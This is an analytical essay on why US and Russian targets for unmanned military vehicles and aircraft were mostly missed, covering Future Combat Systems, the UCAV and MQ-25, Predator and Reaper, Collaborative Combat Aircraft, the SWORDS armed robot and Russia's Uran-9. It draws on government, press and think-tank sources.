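In 2004 the Army restructured the programme, restored the deferred systems and delayed the first operational brigade by about four years. The ARV, the largest robot in the plan, was to stay in research under the Army and DARPA through 2006 and might then enter full development. Instead, the Army dropped it again in the cuts of early 2007, before it reached that stage. Money was a main reason for both the earlier deferral and the 2007 decision.

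By 2009 the estimated cost was $159 billion, up 73 percent, even though the programme had fewer systems. The Army was considering asking for $19 billion more, and it proposed delaying upgrades to its existing Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles to free up funds. GAO observed that the Army kept its development costs in line by giving up capabilities, and that at some point, which nobody had specified, the result would no longer be good enough.

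The network was in worse condition than most of the vehicles. A full brigade might need as many as 5,000 radios, and the Army had tested the network with 30. The radios were meant to relay messages for one another as they moved, without fixed towers. Networks of that kind slow down as they grow, so success with 30 radios was little evidence that 5,000 would work. Army officials thought the radios would not fully meet the programme's needs until about 2017 or 2018, even with extra money and no setbacks. The estimated amount of software had more than tripled, to over 100 million lines of code.

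GAO's more fundamental criticism was that the Army would design the vehicles before the first large test, with a real unit, of the network they depended on. That test was planned for 2012, a year before the production decision. By the time of that decision, Congress would have been asked for more than $50 billion. In GAO's experience, development costs rose by an average of 4.8 percent in programmes that started with mature technology and 34.9 percent in those that did not. But GAO wrote that the gaps in 2009 were not necessarily avoidable and reflected how early in its development the programme really was.

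Congress had also become uneasy about Future Combat Systems. In its defence act for 2007, it ordered a formal review to decide whether the programme should continue, change or end. The act was named after John Warner, the senator whose robot goal depended on the programme, in honour of his long service.

On April 6, 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the programme's manned vehicles, without waiting for the review that the Pentagon had tentatively scheduled for May. He said that their designers had expected light weight and good information to make up for thin armour, and that this ignored what the Army had learned from close fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The plan also had no place for the heavily armoured, mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. And he thought the contract gave the companies too little reason to perform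 well. The Pentagon formally ended Future Combat Systems that June, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion on it.

Gates did not cite the ground robots as a reason. He wanted to speed up the parts of the programme that could go to existing brigades, and the Army kept the SUGV, the MULE and the ANS in a smaller follow-on programme for its infantry. The Army had dropped the transport and mine-clearing MULEs by early 2010, and in 2011 it cancelled the armed MULE and the ANS. The SUGV, which was the easiest to develop, went into limited production.

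### How far the robots were to blame

The robots were too small a part of the budget to have caused the programme's failure. At the prices quoted in 2004, all 1,215 SUGVs would have cost about $36 million and the 675 ARVs about $3.4 billion. The test office gave no price for the MULE, but even if each one had cost as much as an ARV, which was two or three times heavier, the whole robot fleet would have cost $9.4 billion. That was a tenth of the original $92 billion estimate for the programme and 6 percent of the later $159 billion. The fleet total excludes development, weapons and sensors, and early prices for military equipment tend to be low. But the programme's cost grew by $67 billion, and the robots could account for only a small part of the increase, particularly since the Army had cut the most expensive of them.

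A better explanation starts with the vehicles' weight. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (Pernin et al., 2012), a RAND Corporation study for the Army, argued that the Army committed to demanding requirements before it knew what was technically possible. An important example was the requirement that vehicles fit in a C-130 transport plane. To meet it, designers left off armour, so the brigade's survival depended on the network and on devices to shoot down rockets, neither of which was ready. As the Army put protection back, the manned vehicles grew well beyond 20 tons and could no longer be easily transported by air, which had been the reason for making them so light.

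The Iraq war then exposed the weakness of relying on better information for protection. Such information may help a crew avoid a tank several kilometres away, but it helps much less against a bomb buried under the road they have to use. GAO also reported that the rush to build mine-resistant trucks for the war took subcontractors away from the programme's new cannon, the manned vehicle that was furthest along.

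Roadside bombs were only part of the reason Future Combat Systems was cancelled. Its cost estimate, radios and armour all had problems that had little to do with Iraq, and a peacetime Army might also have cancelled it a few years later. The bombs gave Gates a clear reason to stop in 2009, when the most expensive work had yet to be done.

In 2009, the robots were mostly cancelled along with the rest of the programme. The cancellation alone is not strong evidence that ground robots did not work, because the same decision also ended a manned howitzer, and howitzers were already known to work.

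The Army dropped larger robots both before and after Gates cancelled the manned vehicles. It gave up the ARV twice while Future Combat Systems was still well funded. The MULE and the ANS survived the cancellation and continued in a programme with far fewer other parts that could fail, but the Army dropped them within about two years. Even if Gates had kept the manned vehicles, the Army would probably have missed the one-third goal in 2015, because it had no ARV, no finished system for driving the MULE and almost no slack in its production schedule.

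Congress's definition of unmanned vehicles accepted remote control, so the Army could have counted MULEs steered by joystick toward its required share without using the ANS. But remote control would have made the MULEs rely more on the radio network, which would have had to carry video from every robot. The network was the least proven part of the design. It was meant to have 5,000 nodes, and the Army had tried it out with 30.

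## Unmanned strike aircraft after the 2010 goal

The other half of Congress's goal was for one-third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet to be unmanned by 2010. This depended on a much smaller programme than Future Combat Systems. In the late 1990s DARPA and the Air Force began work on an Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV), and in 1999 Boeing won the contract to build two X-45A demonstrators. The UCAV's first job would be to destroy the radars and missile batteries that protect an enemy's airspace, which is very dangerous work for a pilot. It was meant to be stealthy and fly itself from takeoff to landing, but humans would still take part in choosing targets and releasing weapons.

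### More capability in less time

Officials wanted the UCAV to cost a third as much as the new Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, and at least 75 percent less to operate. Part of the saving would come from storage, since the Air Force could remove the aircraft's wings and leave it in a crate for up to ten years until a war began.

Then Air Force leaders asked for more range. The designers needed space in the wings for fuel, so they made them permanent and gave up the crate. The Air Force also wanted the UCAV to jam enemy radars, because the Navy's jamming aircraft were getting old. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept moving the dates earlier, as GAO described in June 2003.

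| Plan made in | Full development starts | First deliveries | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2007 | 2011 | Original plan |
| 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | The Air Force wanted the aircraft sooner |
| 2002 | 2003 | 2007 | The defense secretary's office wanted it sooner still, and postponed attacks on mobile air defences |
| Late 2002 | 2004 | 2007 | The Air Force added jamming and longer range |

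When Congress set its goal in 2000, the programme expected to deliver its first aircraft in 2011, a year after the deadline. The 2001 plan brought only the first deliveries forward to 2010, but the goal required at least 30 aircraft by then.

GAO mainly criticized the Air Force for asking for more while allowing less time. The contractor had identified 15 technologies, processes and features that the UCAV needed. All 15 would have been low-risk by the start of full development under the 2000 plan, but most would still have been medium-risk under the plan of late 2002. In mid-2003, officials rated ten as medium-risk, meaning they had a 30 to 70 percent chance of working as intended in the first operational aircraft, and five as high-risk, meaning they had a chance below 30 percent.

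If those chances were independent, the probability of all 15 working would be at most 0.7¹⁰ × 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 15,000. The real probability was higher, because related technologies tend to succeed or fail together and testing was supposed to reduce the risks. But by February 2003 the programme had finished only 55 of its 160 planned demonstrations and had not begun the hardest ones, in which several aircraft would work together or hunt mobile targets.

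In its fiscal 2004 budget proposal, the Air Force cut all money for the UCAV beyond two prototypes already under contract, because it thought the next version, the X-45B, was too small. The defense secretary's office then cancelled the X-45B and merged the UCAV programme with the Navy's. The joint programme would use two larger designs, Boeing's X-45C and Northrop Grumman's X-47B. At 35,000 pounds, the X-45C would weigh almost three times as much as the X-45A.

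GAO thought this was an improvement because it gave engineers several more years. But GAO warned that the first operational aircraft might now arrive after 2010, that the two services would want different things, and that both would have to keep paying for the work while also buying F-22s and F-35s.

### From strike drone to tanker

The Pentagon ended the joint programme in early 2006, after less than three years. The Air Force turned to a new long-range bomber, which eventually became the crewed B-21. The Navy kept the X-47B as a demonstrator for aircraft carriers. Paisley (2007) wrote in *UAVs (Follow Up)* that landing an unmanned 20,000-pound jet on a ship would frighten even the hardiest deck crew.

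By 2010 the Air Force had retired its F-117s and lost one of its 21 B-2s. Ten unmanned aircraft would have made up a third of its actual deep-strike fleet, though the law based its goal on the larger fleet planned in 2000. The closest known candidate was the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that the Air Force had acknowledged in 2009, so American engineers could already build a drone to enter defended airspace secretly. The RQ-170 is not publicly known to have carried weapons.

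On July 10, 2013, an X-47B landed on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush off the coast of Virginia. It flew its own approach while an operator on the ship monitored it. It landed twice that day, but on its third approach it detected a fault in a navigation computer and diverted to an airfield. In 2015 it became the first unmanned aircraft to refuel in flight. It had space for bombs, but the Navy never armed it.

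After the landings, the Navy still had to decide what its next carrier drone should do. Navy leaders mainly wanted a surveillance aircraft that could stay up for a long time over lightly defended areas and carry a few weapons. John McCain, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and others in Congress wanted a stealthy long-range bomber. In its February 2016 budget request, the Navy instead asked for an unmanned tanker, which became the MQ-25 Stingray.

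A tanker was easier to build and justify. It can stay away from enemy air defences, so it needs less stealth, and it doesn't attack anything. The Navy also needed one urgently because its F/A-18 fighters were using many of their flights to refuel other F/A-18s.

Even so, the tanker is late. When Boeing won the contract in August 2018, the Navy planned for initial operational capability in 2024. By July 2026 the production design had flown only twice, according to *U.S. Navy's MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight* (Satam, 2026). Precision-landing trials and tests in the airspace around a carrier were still to come when the defence news provider Shephard published *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*.

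The Navy approved production of the MQ-25 tanker in May 2026 and four months later signed a $562 million contract for the first three production aircraft and some parts for three more. Deliveries are due to start in 2029, and the planned total is 76 aircraft, including nine for development and testing (Seapower Magazine, *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, 2026). If that schedule holds, the first production aircraft will arrive five years after the Navy had planned to have the tanker in operation. The MQ-25 would not count toward the 2010 goal in any case, since it is not meant to get through air defences.

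### A graph from 2005 and the last manned fighter

In August 2005, while the joint programme was still under way, the Pentagon published a roadmap for unmanned aircraft. One of its graphs showed these aircraft starting to do the work of the F-14, F-15 and F-16 between 2020 and 2025, and complementing the newer F-22 and F/A-18E/F between 2025 and 2030. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* called this a surprise, because people had expected unmanned air combat to arrive much later.

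The first of those periods is over, and its forecast was wrong. The F-14 left service in 2006, and crewed fighters took over its work. In July 2020, just as the period began, the Air Force ordered eight new crewed F-15s for $1.2 billion, according to Shephard. The forecast came closest to success in August 2025, when the U.S. Air Force announced that a prototype drone fighter had begun flight tests. The second forecast could still come true, since the Air Force plans to fly drones of that kind beside its F-22s before 2030.

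Senior officials made the bolder prediction that the F-35 would be the last manned American fighter. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May 2009 that some people saw the F-35 that way and that he was inclined to agree. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus was more definite in April 2015, saying the F-35 "almost certainly will be" the last manned strike fighter his department would ever buy or fly.

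Boeing won a contract in March 2025 to build the F-47, a crewed fighter for the Air Force. *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy's F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter* (Losey, 2026) reports that the company won a contract worth more than $20 billion on September 29, 2026, for the Navy's F/A-XX, which is also crewed. The Pentagon could still cancel both aircraft, but on present plans Mullen and Mabus were wrong. Mullen deserves some credit for hedging. Mabus had a reason to be emphatic, since he was announcing a new office for unmanned systems in the same speech.

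In April 2025, Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, then the Navy's director of air warfare, applied the claim to the next aircraft, saying the F/A-XX "could be" the Navy's last manned tactical fighter. He was speaking at the conference where Mabus had spoken ten years earlier. Forecasts like this are hard to score because they have no date. A single contract for another crewed fighter can refute one, but confirming it takes decades without such a contract.

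### The growth of Predator and Reaper

While work on the strike drones stalled, the Air Force rushed to buy slow, propeller-driven drones. The Predator began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft in the 1990s, and the Air Force armed it with missiles in 2001. The Air Force first ordered the larger Reaper in 2002 and put it into service in 2007. Crews flew both by remote control, usually over a satellite link from bases in the United States.

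The Air Force measures this force mainly in round-the-clock patrols, each of which needs several aircraft in rotation. In his April 2009 speech cancelling the Army's new vehicles, Robert Gates set a target of 50 patrols by fiscal 2011. He said this was 62 percent more than the current level and 127 percent more than a year or so earlier, which implies about 31 patrols in 2009 and 22 in early 2008.

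| Year | Patrols | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About 31 | 195 Predators and 28 Reapers bought so far |
| 2011 | 50 | 268 Predators bought, the last of them that year |
| 2014 | 65 | More than 100 Reapers in the fleet |

The Air Force met Gates's target on time. Any estimate of how often military robotics targets fail has to include this one, because it was a numerical target for unmanned aircraft with a deadline, set by a defense secretary. It was an easier kind of target than Congress's, since Gates looked only two years ahead and asked for more of an aircraft that was already in production and flying in combat.

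In about 2012 the Congressional Research Service counted nearly 7,500 unmanned aircraft and roughly 10,800 crewed ones in the armed forces as a whole, so 41 percent were unmanned. That share would have met Congress's goal as the press loosely reported it, a third of all aircraft. But more than 5,000 of the drones were Ravens, small hand-launched surveillance aircraft, and without them the share falls to about 17 percent.

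### Why the slow aircraft succeeded

The most important difference between Predators and UCAVs was where they flew. In Iraq after 2003 and in Afghanistan, the enemy had no fighters and few missiles that could reach a Predator, and nobody was seriously jamming its satellite link. The aircraft could therefore be slow and visible, and its crew could make nearly all the decisions. A UCAV needed stealth to survive against radars and missiles. It also needed autonomy to keep operating when it lost its link or when using the radio might reveal it, and officials still rated autonomous operation as immature in 2003.

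A Predator could also watch one house for most of a day, which a fighter does badly, and the commanders fighting those wars wanted as much of that surveillance as they could get. A strike drone would do what fighters and bombers already did, so it had to compete for money with the F-22 and F-35 before it was proven.

The Air Force also tolerated Predator losses that would have led it to ground a crewed fighter. By 2009 about a third of the Predators it had bought had crashed, but it replaced them and kept flying. It could improve the aircraft and its tactics in a real war, while UCAV engineers had only two demonstrators to fly on a test range.

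Reluctance in the Air Force probably slowed both unmanned strike aircraft and surveillance drones. Some people blame its pilots, who had an obvious interest in keeping aircraft crewed. The service tried to cut the UCAV's funding, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in 2008 that getting it to send more surveillance aircraft to the wars was "like pulling teeth". Surveillance drones multiplied anyway, because in the Predator's case a war and an impatient Gates overcame the reluctance.

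The Pentagon knew that this success might not carry over to a war against a better-armed enemy. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) said the recent wars had proved unmanned systems useful, but warned that a shift towards Asia might require them to operate in contested airspace. It also reported that proposed spending on developing and buying unmanned aircraft had fallen by 33.4 percent in a year. Its summary predicted large advances if the department solved a list of problems, but gave no numbers against which to check that prediction.

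The warning proved correct between 2023 and 2025, when the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen without a modern air force, shot down more than a dozen Reapers. The Air Force now plans to replace the Reaper with a cheaper drone, with 100 in use by 2029 and 500 by 2032.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's current attempt at an unmanned fighter is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone that would carry missiles, sensors or jammers alongside crewed fighters. It would fly itself, following general directions from the pilot of a crewed fighter. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to develop the first version.

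| Date of statement | Number of CCAs | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 100 | On order or delivered | 2029 |
| June 2026 | Over 150 | Procured | End of the decade |
| September 2026 | At least 500 | In service | 2032 |
| June 2026 | About 1,000 | Fielded | None |

The 2024 figure came from Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'* reports that he also mentioned an eventual fleet of 1,000 to 2,000. The third column matters for scoring because the Air Force could meet Kendall's standard by signing a contract, whereas his successor, Troy Meink, promised 500 aircraft "in service", which is much harder to achieve.

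On June 17, 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force ordered both designs, now named the FQ-42 and FQ-44, into production. The contracts cover the first three batches, and each aircraft should cost less than about $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The UCAV's managers had aimed for the same fraction. A General Atomics prototype had crashed in April, but flights resumed about six weeks later with corrected software.

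Anduril's Ohio factory completed its first aircraft in July (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). In December the General Atomics aircraft fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). An experimental unit is flying CCAs to work out how to use them. The aircraft have not been fielded yet, but no earlier American programme for an unmanned fighter reached a production contract.

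The target of 500 CCAs is still ambitious. If the Air Force has 150 at the end of 2030, it must add 175 a year to reach 500 by the end of 2032. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) puts the first-year procurement request at $996.5 million, which would buy 33 aircraft at $30 million each if it paid for nothing else. Officials say the actual price is lower but have classified it. Critics quoted by Asia Times expected no meaningful number of CCAs before September 2029 and complained that the target price had risen from $3 million to $25–30 million.

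The Air Force has also barely started planning how to maintain them. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads the command responsible for equipment and upkeep, said, "we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework". *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026) also reports that her maintenance centre was about 2,600 people short and that the Air Force lacked $14 billion worth of spare parts for its existing aircraft.

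There is some reason to expect a better result than in 2003. The Air Force ruined the UCAV's schedule by asking for a bigger and more capable aircraft. This time, Meink was leaning towards a simpler and cheaper second version, according to Tirpak (2025) in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus*. Wargames had suggested that many basic drones would be more useful in the Pacific than a few excellent ones.

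The Air Force has ordered its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) before choosing the main software that will fly them. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it in two six-month rounds. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives summer 2027 as the planned date for the final choice, by which time the winning software must be good enough for a first operational unit.

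## Armed ground robots in Iraq and Syria

The armed robots of Future Combat Systems never reached a unit. While the Army was still designing them, it bought thousands of small unarmed robots for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2007 it sent three robots armed with machine guns to Iraq. About a decade later, Russia tested a much larger armed robot in Syria. The unarmed robots became routine equipment within a few years, but neither armed model did what its makers had promised.

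### Bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

American soldiers began using small robots in 2002 to search caves in Afghanistan. Demand grew once insurgents in Iraq turned to roadside bombs. Attacks with these bombs peaked in 2006 at nearly 2,000 a month, according to *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009). From a safe distance, a bomb squad would drive a robot up to a suspicious object, study it through the robot's camera and take the bomb apart with a gripper. The two main models were the 42-pound PackBot and the Talon, which weighed a little over 100 pounds.

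The military's own totals come from the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007).

| Year | Robots | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 22 | Afghanistan only, with no repair support |
| 2004 | 162 | Bomb disposal, with robots from five makers |
| 2005 | 1,800 | Work against mines, and security |
| 2006 | 4,000 | Use by engineers and infantry to clear routes |
| 2007 | 5,000 | More training and repair teams |

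Other counts differ, but all the sources describe very fast growth. Singer gives about 12,000 robots in Iraq alone by the end of 2008. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by an Army officer at the Naval War College, cites a Pentagon figure of at least 6,000 for both wars.

The Army correctly forecast how many of these robots it would have. In May 2006 The Vindicator's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives* reported that the Army had 2,400 and would have 4,000 by the end of the year. The second figure matches the project office's later total. Like Robert Gates's target for drone patrols, this forecast covered only a short period and concerned a machine that troops were already using.

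In 2006, the project office counted 30,000 robot missions in Iraq, 11,100 bombs found and cleared, and 150 robots destroyed, or one for every 200 missions. Mechanics made about 16,000 repairs a year, roughly four per robot. Bomb squads were supposed to send a robot first and put on a protective suit only where the terrain stopped the robot.

*Unmanned Systems Acquisition and Technology Development* (Gilge, 2010) gives the same 30,000 missions for the whole period from 2001 to 2008, so one of the two documents is probably wrong. That would average fewer than 4,000 missions a year, which seems low for a war with almost 2,000 bomb attacks a month. However, the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, cited a report that only a little over 1,000 bombs had been dealt with by the end of 2005.

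The use of these robots grew quickly, but soldiers steered them by remote control and delegated almost no decisions to them. The Heritage Foundation nevertheless argued that the robots' success justified funding the goal of making a third of armed vehicles robotic by 2015. Success at bomb disposal was weak support for that goal, since a robotic fighting vehicle would have to do a very different job.

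### Three robots with machine guns

The armed robot, SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System), was a Talon with a machine gun in place of its gripper. The Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, published in January 2005, reports that the operator stood up to half a mile away with a 30-pound control box, picked out a target on a video screen and pressed a button to fire. Adding the weapon took six months and cost about $2 million.

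The same article reported that the Army was about to send 18 of the robots to Iraq, starting in March or April 2005. A month earlier, an article on a Defense Department website had said that soldiers might have armed robots as "battle buddies" by early 2005. In Magnuson's *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, Charlie Dean, a manager at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, forecast "a huge revolution" within two months. Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* (2005) predicted that within ten years infantry would go into battle with autonomous robots close behind them.

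The Army sent three SWORDS robots in June 2007, more than two years late and only a sixth of the number announced. The ten-year forecast also failed, since by December 2015 American infantry did not routinely go into battle with autonomous robots of any kind.

Jim Lowrie, the president of a company that developed military robots, made a more cautious prediction to the Los Angeles Times. He expected, correctly in the case of SWORDS, that a person would decide who was friend and who was foe "for the foreseeable future", because that would be hard for a machine to do alone.

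The robots hardly moved in Iraq. Senior Army leaders were uneasy about sending them on combat missions, so soldiers placed them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, the Foster-Miller vice president in charge of the Talon, asked in an interview with Magnuson for *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, "Why not just put it on a tripod?" Singer, writing in 2009, lists street patrols and sniping among the robots' uses, but the account of fixed positions is more believable because Quinn had a commercial reason to advertise any patrols.

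The robots apparently never fired at an enemy. Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the robotics project office, said in a statement quoted by Shay that a division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty. He added that SWORDS "has not yet been used with this weapon in combat". Shay writes that the test ended without a shot.

### Whether a robot turned its gun on American soldiers

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army's executive in charge of ground combat systems, told a robotics conference that the gun on SWORDS had "started moving when it was not intended to move". The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) recast this as a rebellion in which a robot in Iraq had swivelled round and apparently tried to aim at its own side. It also said that the Army had retired the robots from combat.

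Fahey's remarks don't support most of that story. He said that the turret had moved without a command but that the gun had never fired by itself. Soon afterwards he wrote in an email, reported in Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, that SWORDS was still deployed. In a statement for the project office, Gotvald also said that the robots were still in Iraq, and admitted "some technical issues" but did not describe any robot aiming at soldiers.

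Foster-Miller listed three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one, a broken solder joint caused another, and in the third a burnt-out motor let a robot slide backwards down a hill. The company was defending its product, but the robot's design also makes the story doubtful. The gun could turn no more than 20 degrees from straight ahead, according to AFCEA's *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, so the whole vehicle would have had to turn to aim at someone behind it.

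Accounts disagree about which part of the robot moved by itself. Magnuson wrote almost a decade later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, that the chassis had moved at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots left for Iraq. There is no good evidence that a robot in Iraq ever pointed its gun at American troops.

The real faults were still serious. SWORDS needed a human to press the button for every shot, but a bad wire could move the machine while people stood in front of its loaded gun. Fahey said that after the turret moved, "everybody lost confidence in it".

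### Why the Army stopped at three

The Army authorized 80 more SWORDS robots under an urgent request but never bought them. An Army spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) blamed limited funding. At the $200,000 apiece reported in 2005, all 80 would have cost $16 million. In 2008 the Pentagon signed a $286 million contract for up to 3,000 more PackBots. The Pentagon clearly had money for ground robots, so the lack of funding for SWORDS mainly shows that the Army did not want it enough.

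One reason was that nobody had worked out how to use SWORDS. Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who wrote the Army's requirements for small robots, had opposed sending it to Iraq because he doubted its mechanical safety and thought the training was poor. "Nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot," he said in AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*. Quinn saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since the Army could not develop tactics without enough robots to train with.

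England also worried about how a robot would affect a nine-person squad. The soldier steering it could not fire a weapon. Other soldiers might have to give the robot covering fire, and if it broke down, they could not leave its machine gun for the enemy. He feared that an armed robot might put more lives at risk than it saved. *Gun-toting robots* said that a child with a baseball bat could defeat the robot.

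Foster-Miller's next model, MAARS, fixed some of the faults. Its turret could rotate fully, and its lower centre of gravity made it less likely to tip over. Dean said its operators beat every team sent to destroy it in exercises at Fort Benning in 2008. But England didn't regard these exercises as a rigorous test, and the robot had not yet taken part in one with live ammunition.

MAARS did not become a regular Army programme either. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011) lists eight robots, robot families and related systems, and identifies none of them as armed. Fortune (2018) found that no infantry robot that American forces then used or planned to use carried a weapon.

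Fahey warned in 2008 that a bad accident could delay armed robots by 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, yet ten years later the infantry still had no armed robots. Fear of accidents was probably only part of the explanation. The head of Endeavor Robotics, which makes military robots, told Fortune that "just strapping a conventional weapon onto a robot" does not necessarily help ground troops much.

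### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 was far more powerful. About the size of a small tank, it carried a 30 mm cannon, machine guns and anti-tank missiles. Crews steered it by remote control, which was supposed to work from up to three kilometres away.

Most of what the public knows about the Uran-9's performance in Syria comes from an unusually frank conference talk in St Petersburg in April 2018 by Andrei Anisimov of the Russian Defence Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) summarized his findings in English. Among low-rise buildings, operators could control the robot from no more than 300 to 500 metres away. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

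The range fell short by 83 to 90 percent. That comparison is a little unfair if the three-kilometre figure was for open ground, but a robot built to support troops in towns has to work among buildings. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*, Anisimov reported that the Uran-9 could not perform its assigned tasks.

The vehicle had other problems besides its radio link. The cannon sometimes fired late or failed to fire, and it was not stabilized, so the crew had to stop the vehicle before shooting. Wheels and springs in the running gear gave trouble. The sights could identify targets no more than two kilometres away. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) puts their intended daytime range at six kilometres. It also says that operators often drove into obstacles because they could not see properly while the vehicle was moving.

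Some of this was predictable from the Russian ministry's own test video. Bendett points out that in the video the Uran-9 fires its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when standing still. The test ground was a large field with few obstacles. The National Research Council had warned in 2002 that such settings make robots look more mature than they are.

C4Defence repeated a much more favorable account from an unnamed industry source, who said that the vehicle had shown "high performance" in Syria. But the source also said that engineers were trying to improve its range, response time and data link, which fits Anisimov's account better.

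The Russian military accepted the Uran-9 even though the robot had recently failed its trial. In 2018 Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu had said that mass production of ground combat robots might start that year. His forecast was about right, as the manufacturer had nearly finished its first production batch by January 2019, according to Military Periscope (2019).

Anisimov also predicted that unmanned systems would not be able to take part effectively in combat for another 10 to 15 years, except perhaps in one-off attacks on fortified positions with repair crews close by. Drones in Ukraine have already shown that this was too pessimistic if he meant all unmanned systems, but if he meant only ground vehicles like the Uran-9, the forecast period runs until at least 2028.

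### Why the unarmed robots spread

Bomb-disposal robots had a human at the controls, as did SWORDS and the Uran-9. The armed robots differed more in the harm a malfunction could cause. If a bomb-disposal robot moved without a command, the squad might lose the robot or set off a bomb on a road it had already cleared of people. The same fault in an armed robot could kill a soldier or a passer-by. England thought that one civilian death could set research back by a decade.

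Bomb disposal is also a narrow task. The bomb stays where it is, and the team can often close the road and take its time. If the radio link fails for a minute, the team can wait or send another robot. In a firefight, the enemy moves and hides, and a vehicle that stops responding for a minute is an easy target.

Shay explains that concrete and steel weaken a ground robot's radio signal so much that in a town its operator may have to stay within a few dozen yards. Satellite control would not help much, because the picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach an operator in the United States and the command takes as long to return. In that half-second, a robot moving at a slow walk travels 18 inches, far enough to hit a bomb it has just found round a corner.

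The 300 to 500 metres from which crews managed to control the Uran-9 would have been enough for many bomb-disposal jobs, where operators only have to stay clear of the blast, but it was far too short for a substitute tank because it left them within easy reach of enemy weapons. Consistent with this, StrategyPage reports that the Uran-6, an unarmed mine-clearing robot, did better in Syria than the Uran-9.

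Soldiers could also see immediately what a bomb robot was for, because the alternative was to send a person. Using the robot was "better than getting a soldier blown up", as an Army employee put it in DVIDS's *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*. The number of lives SWORDS would have saved is harder to estimate. Gunshots were the second-largest cause of American casualties in Iraq after bombs, so its supporters could reasonably argue for sending a robot round a corner or into a building first. But troops were already using unarmed PackBots and Talons this way. The gun added only the ability to shoot back, which a robot under fire needs less than a soldier does.

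Neither type saved manpower directly. Shay notes that each robot needed its own operator and people to repair it. A bomb squad lost little, since the operator would otherwise have walked up to the bomb, but an infantry squad lost the use of one of its nine soldiers' weapons.

### Russia's target of 30 percent by 2025

The Uran-9 was part of a much larger Russian ambition to robotize the military. English-language sources usually say that Russia aimed to make 30 percent of its military equipment robotic by 2025. Western writers generally attribute the target to the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that oversees Russian arms production. Some say instead that remote-controlled and autonomous machines would provide 30 percent of Russia's combat power by 2030.

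The two versions differ by five years, and one measures equipment while the other measures combat power. An army can count equipment once it decides whether to include items such as rifles and radios, but combat power has no agreed unit. Both versions, like Congress's goal, can be met with remote-controlled machines.

Russia missed the 2025 target by a wide margin for tanks, troop carriers and artillery. Reaching 30 percent would have required three robots for every seven crewed vehicles, but the ground fleet Russia used in Ukraine that year was still overwhelmingly crewed.

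The answer could change if every small drone counts as equipment. Russia now uses so many drones that they could easily outnumber its crewed vehicles and aircraft. But many of them destroy themselves in the attack, so the definition Congress adopted in 2000 would exclude them. It seems fairest to record the target as missed for vehicles and as too vague to score for equipment as a whole. Even if Russia were given credit for its drones, they spread because of a war that the planners had not included in their forecast.

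### A British guess about the 2030s

The best-known British figure came from General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the United Kingdom's armed forces. He told Sky News in November 2020 that he suspected Britain could, in the 2030s, have "an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows?"

Newspapers reported this as a forecast that robots could make up a quarter of the Army. The arithmetic is right, but Carter's last two words show that he was speculating. He gave the number in an interview, and no programme or budget supported it, so an error should count against him much less than a missed official target would.

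His figures implied 90,000 human soldiers, but in March 2021 the government announced that it would cut the regular Army's planned strength from 82,000 to 72,500. It did not adopt the figure of 30,000 robots as a target. Its 2025 defence review proposed that crewed platforms provide 20 percent of the Army's striking power, reusable unmanned platforms 40 percent, and shells, missiles and one-way drones the other 40 percent.

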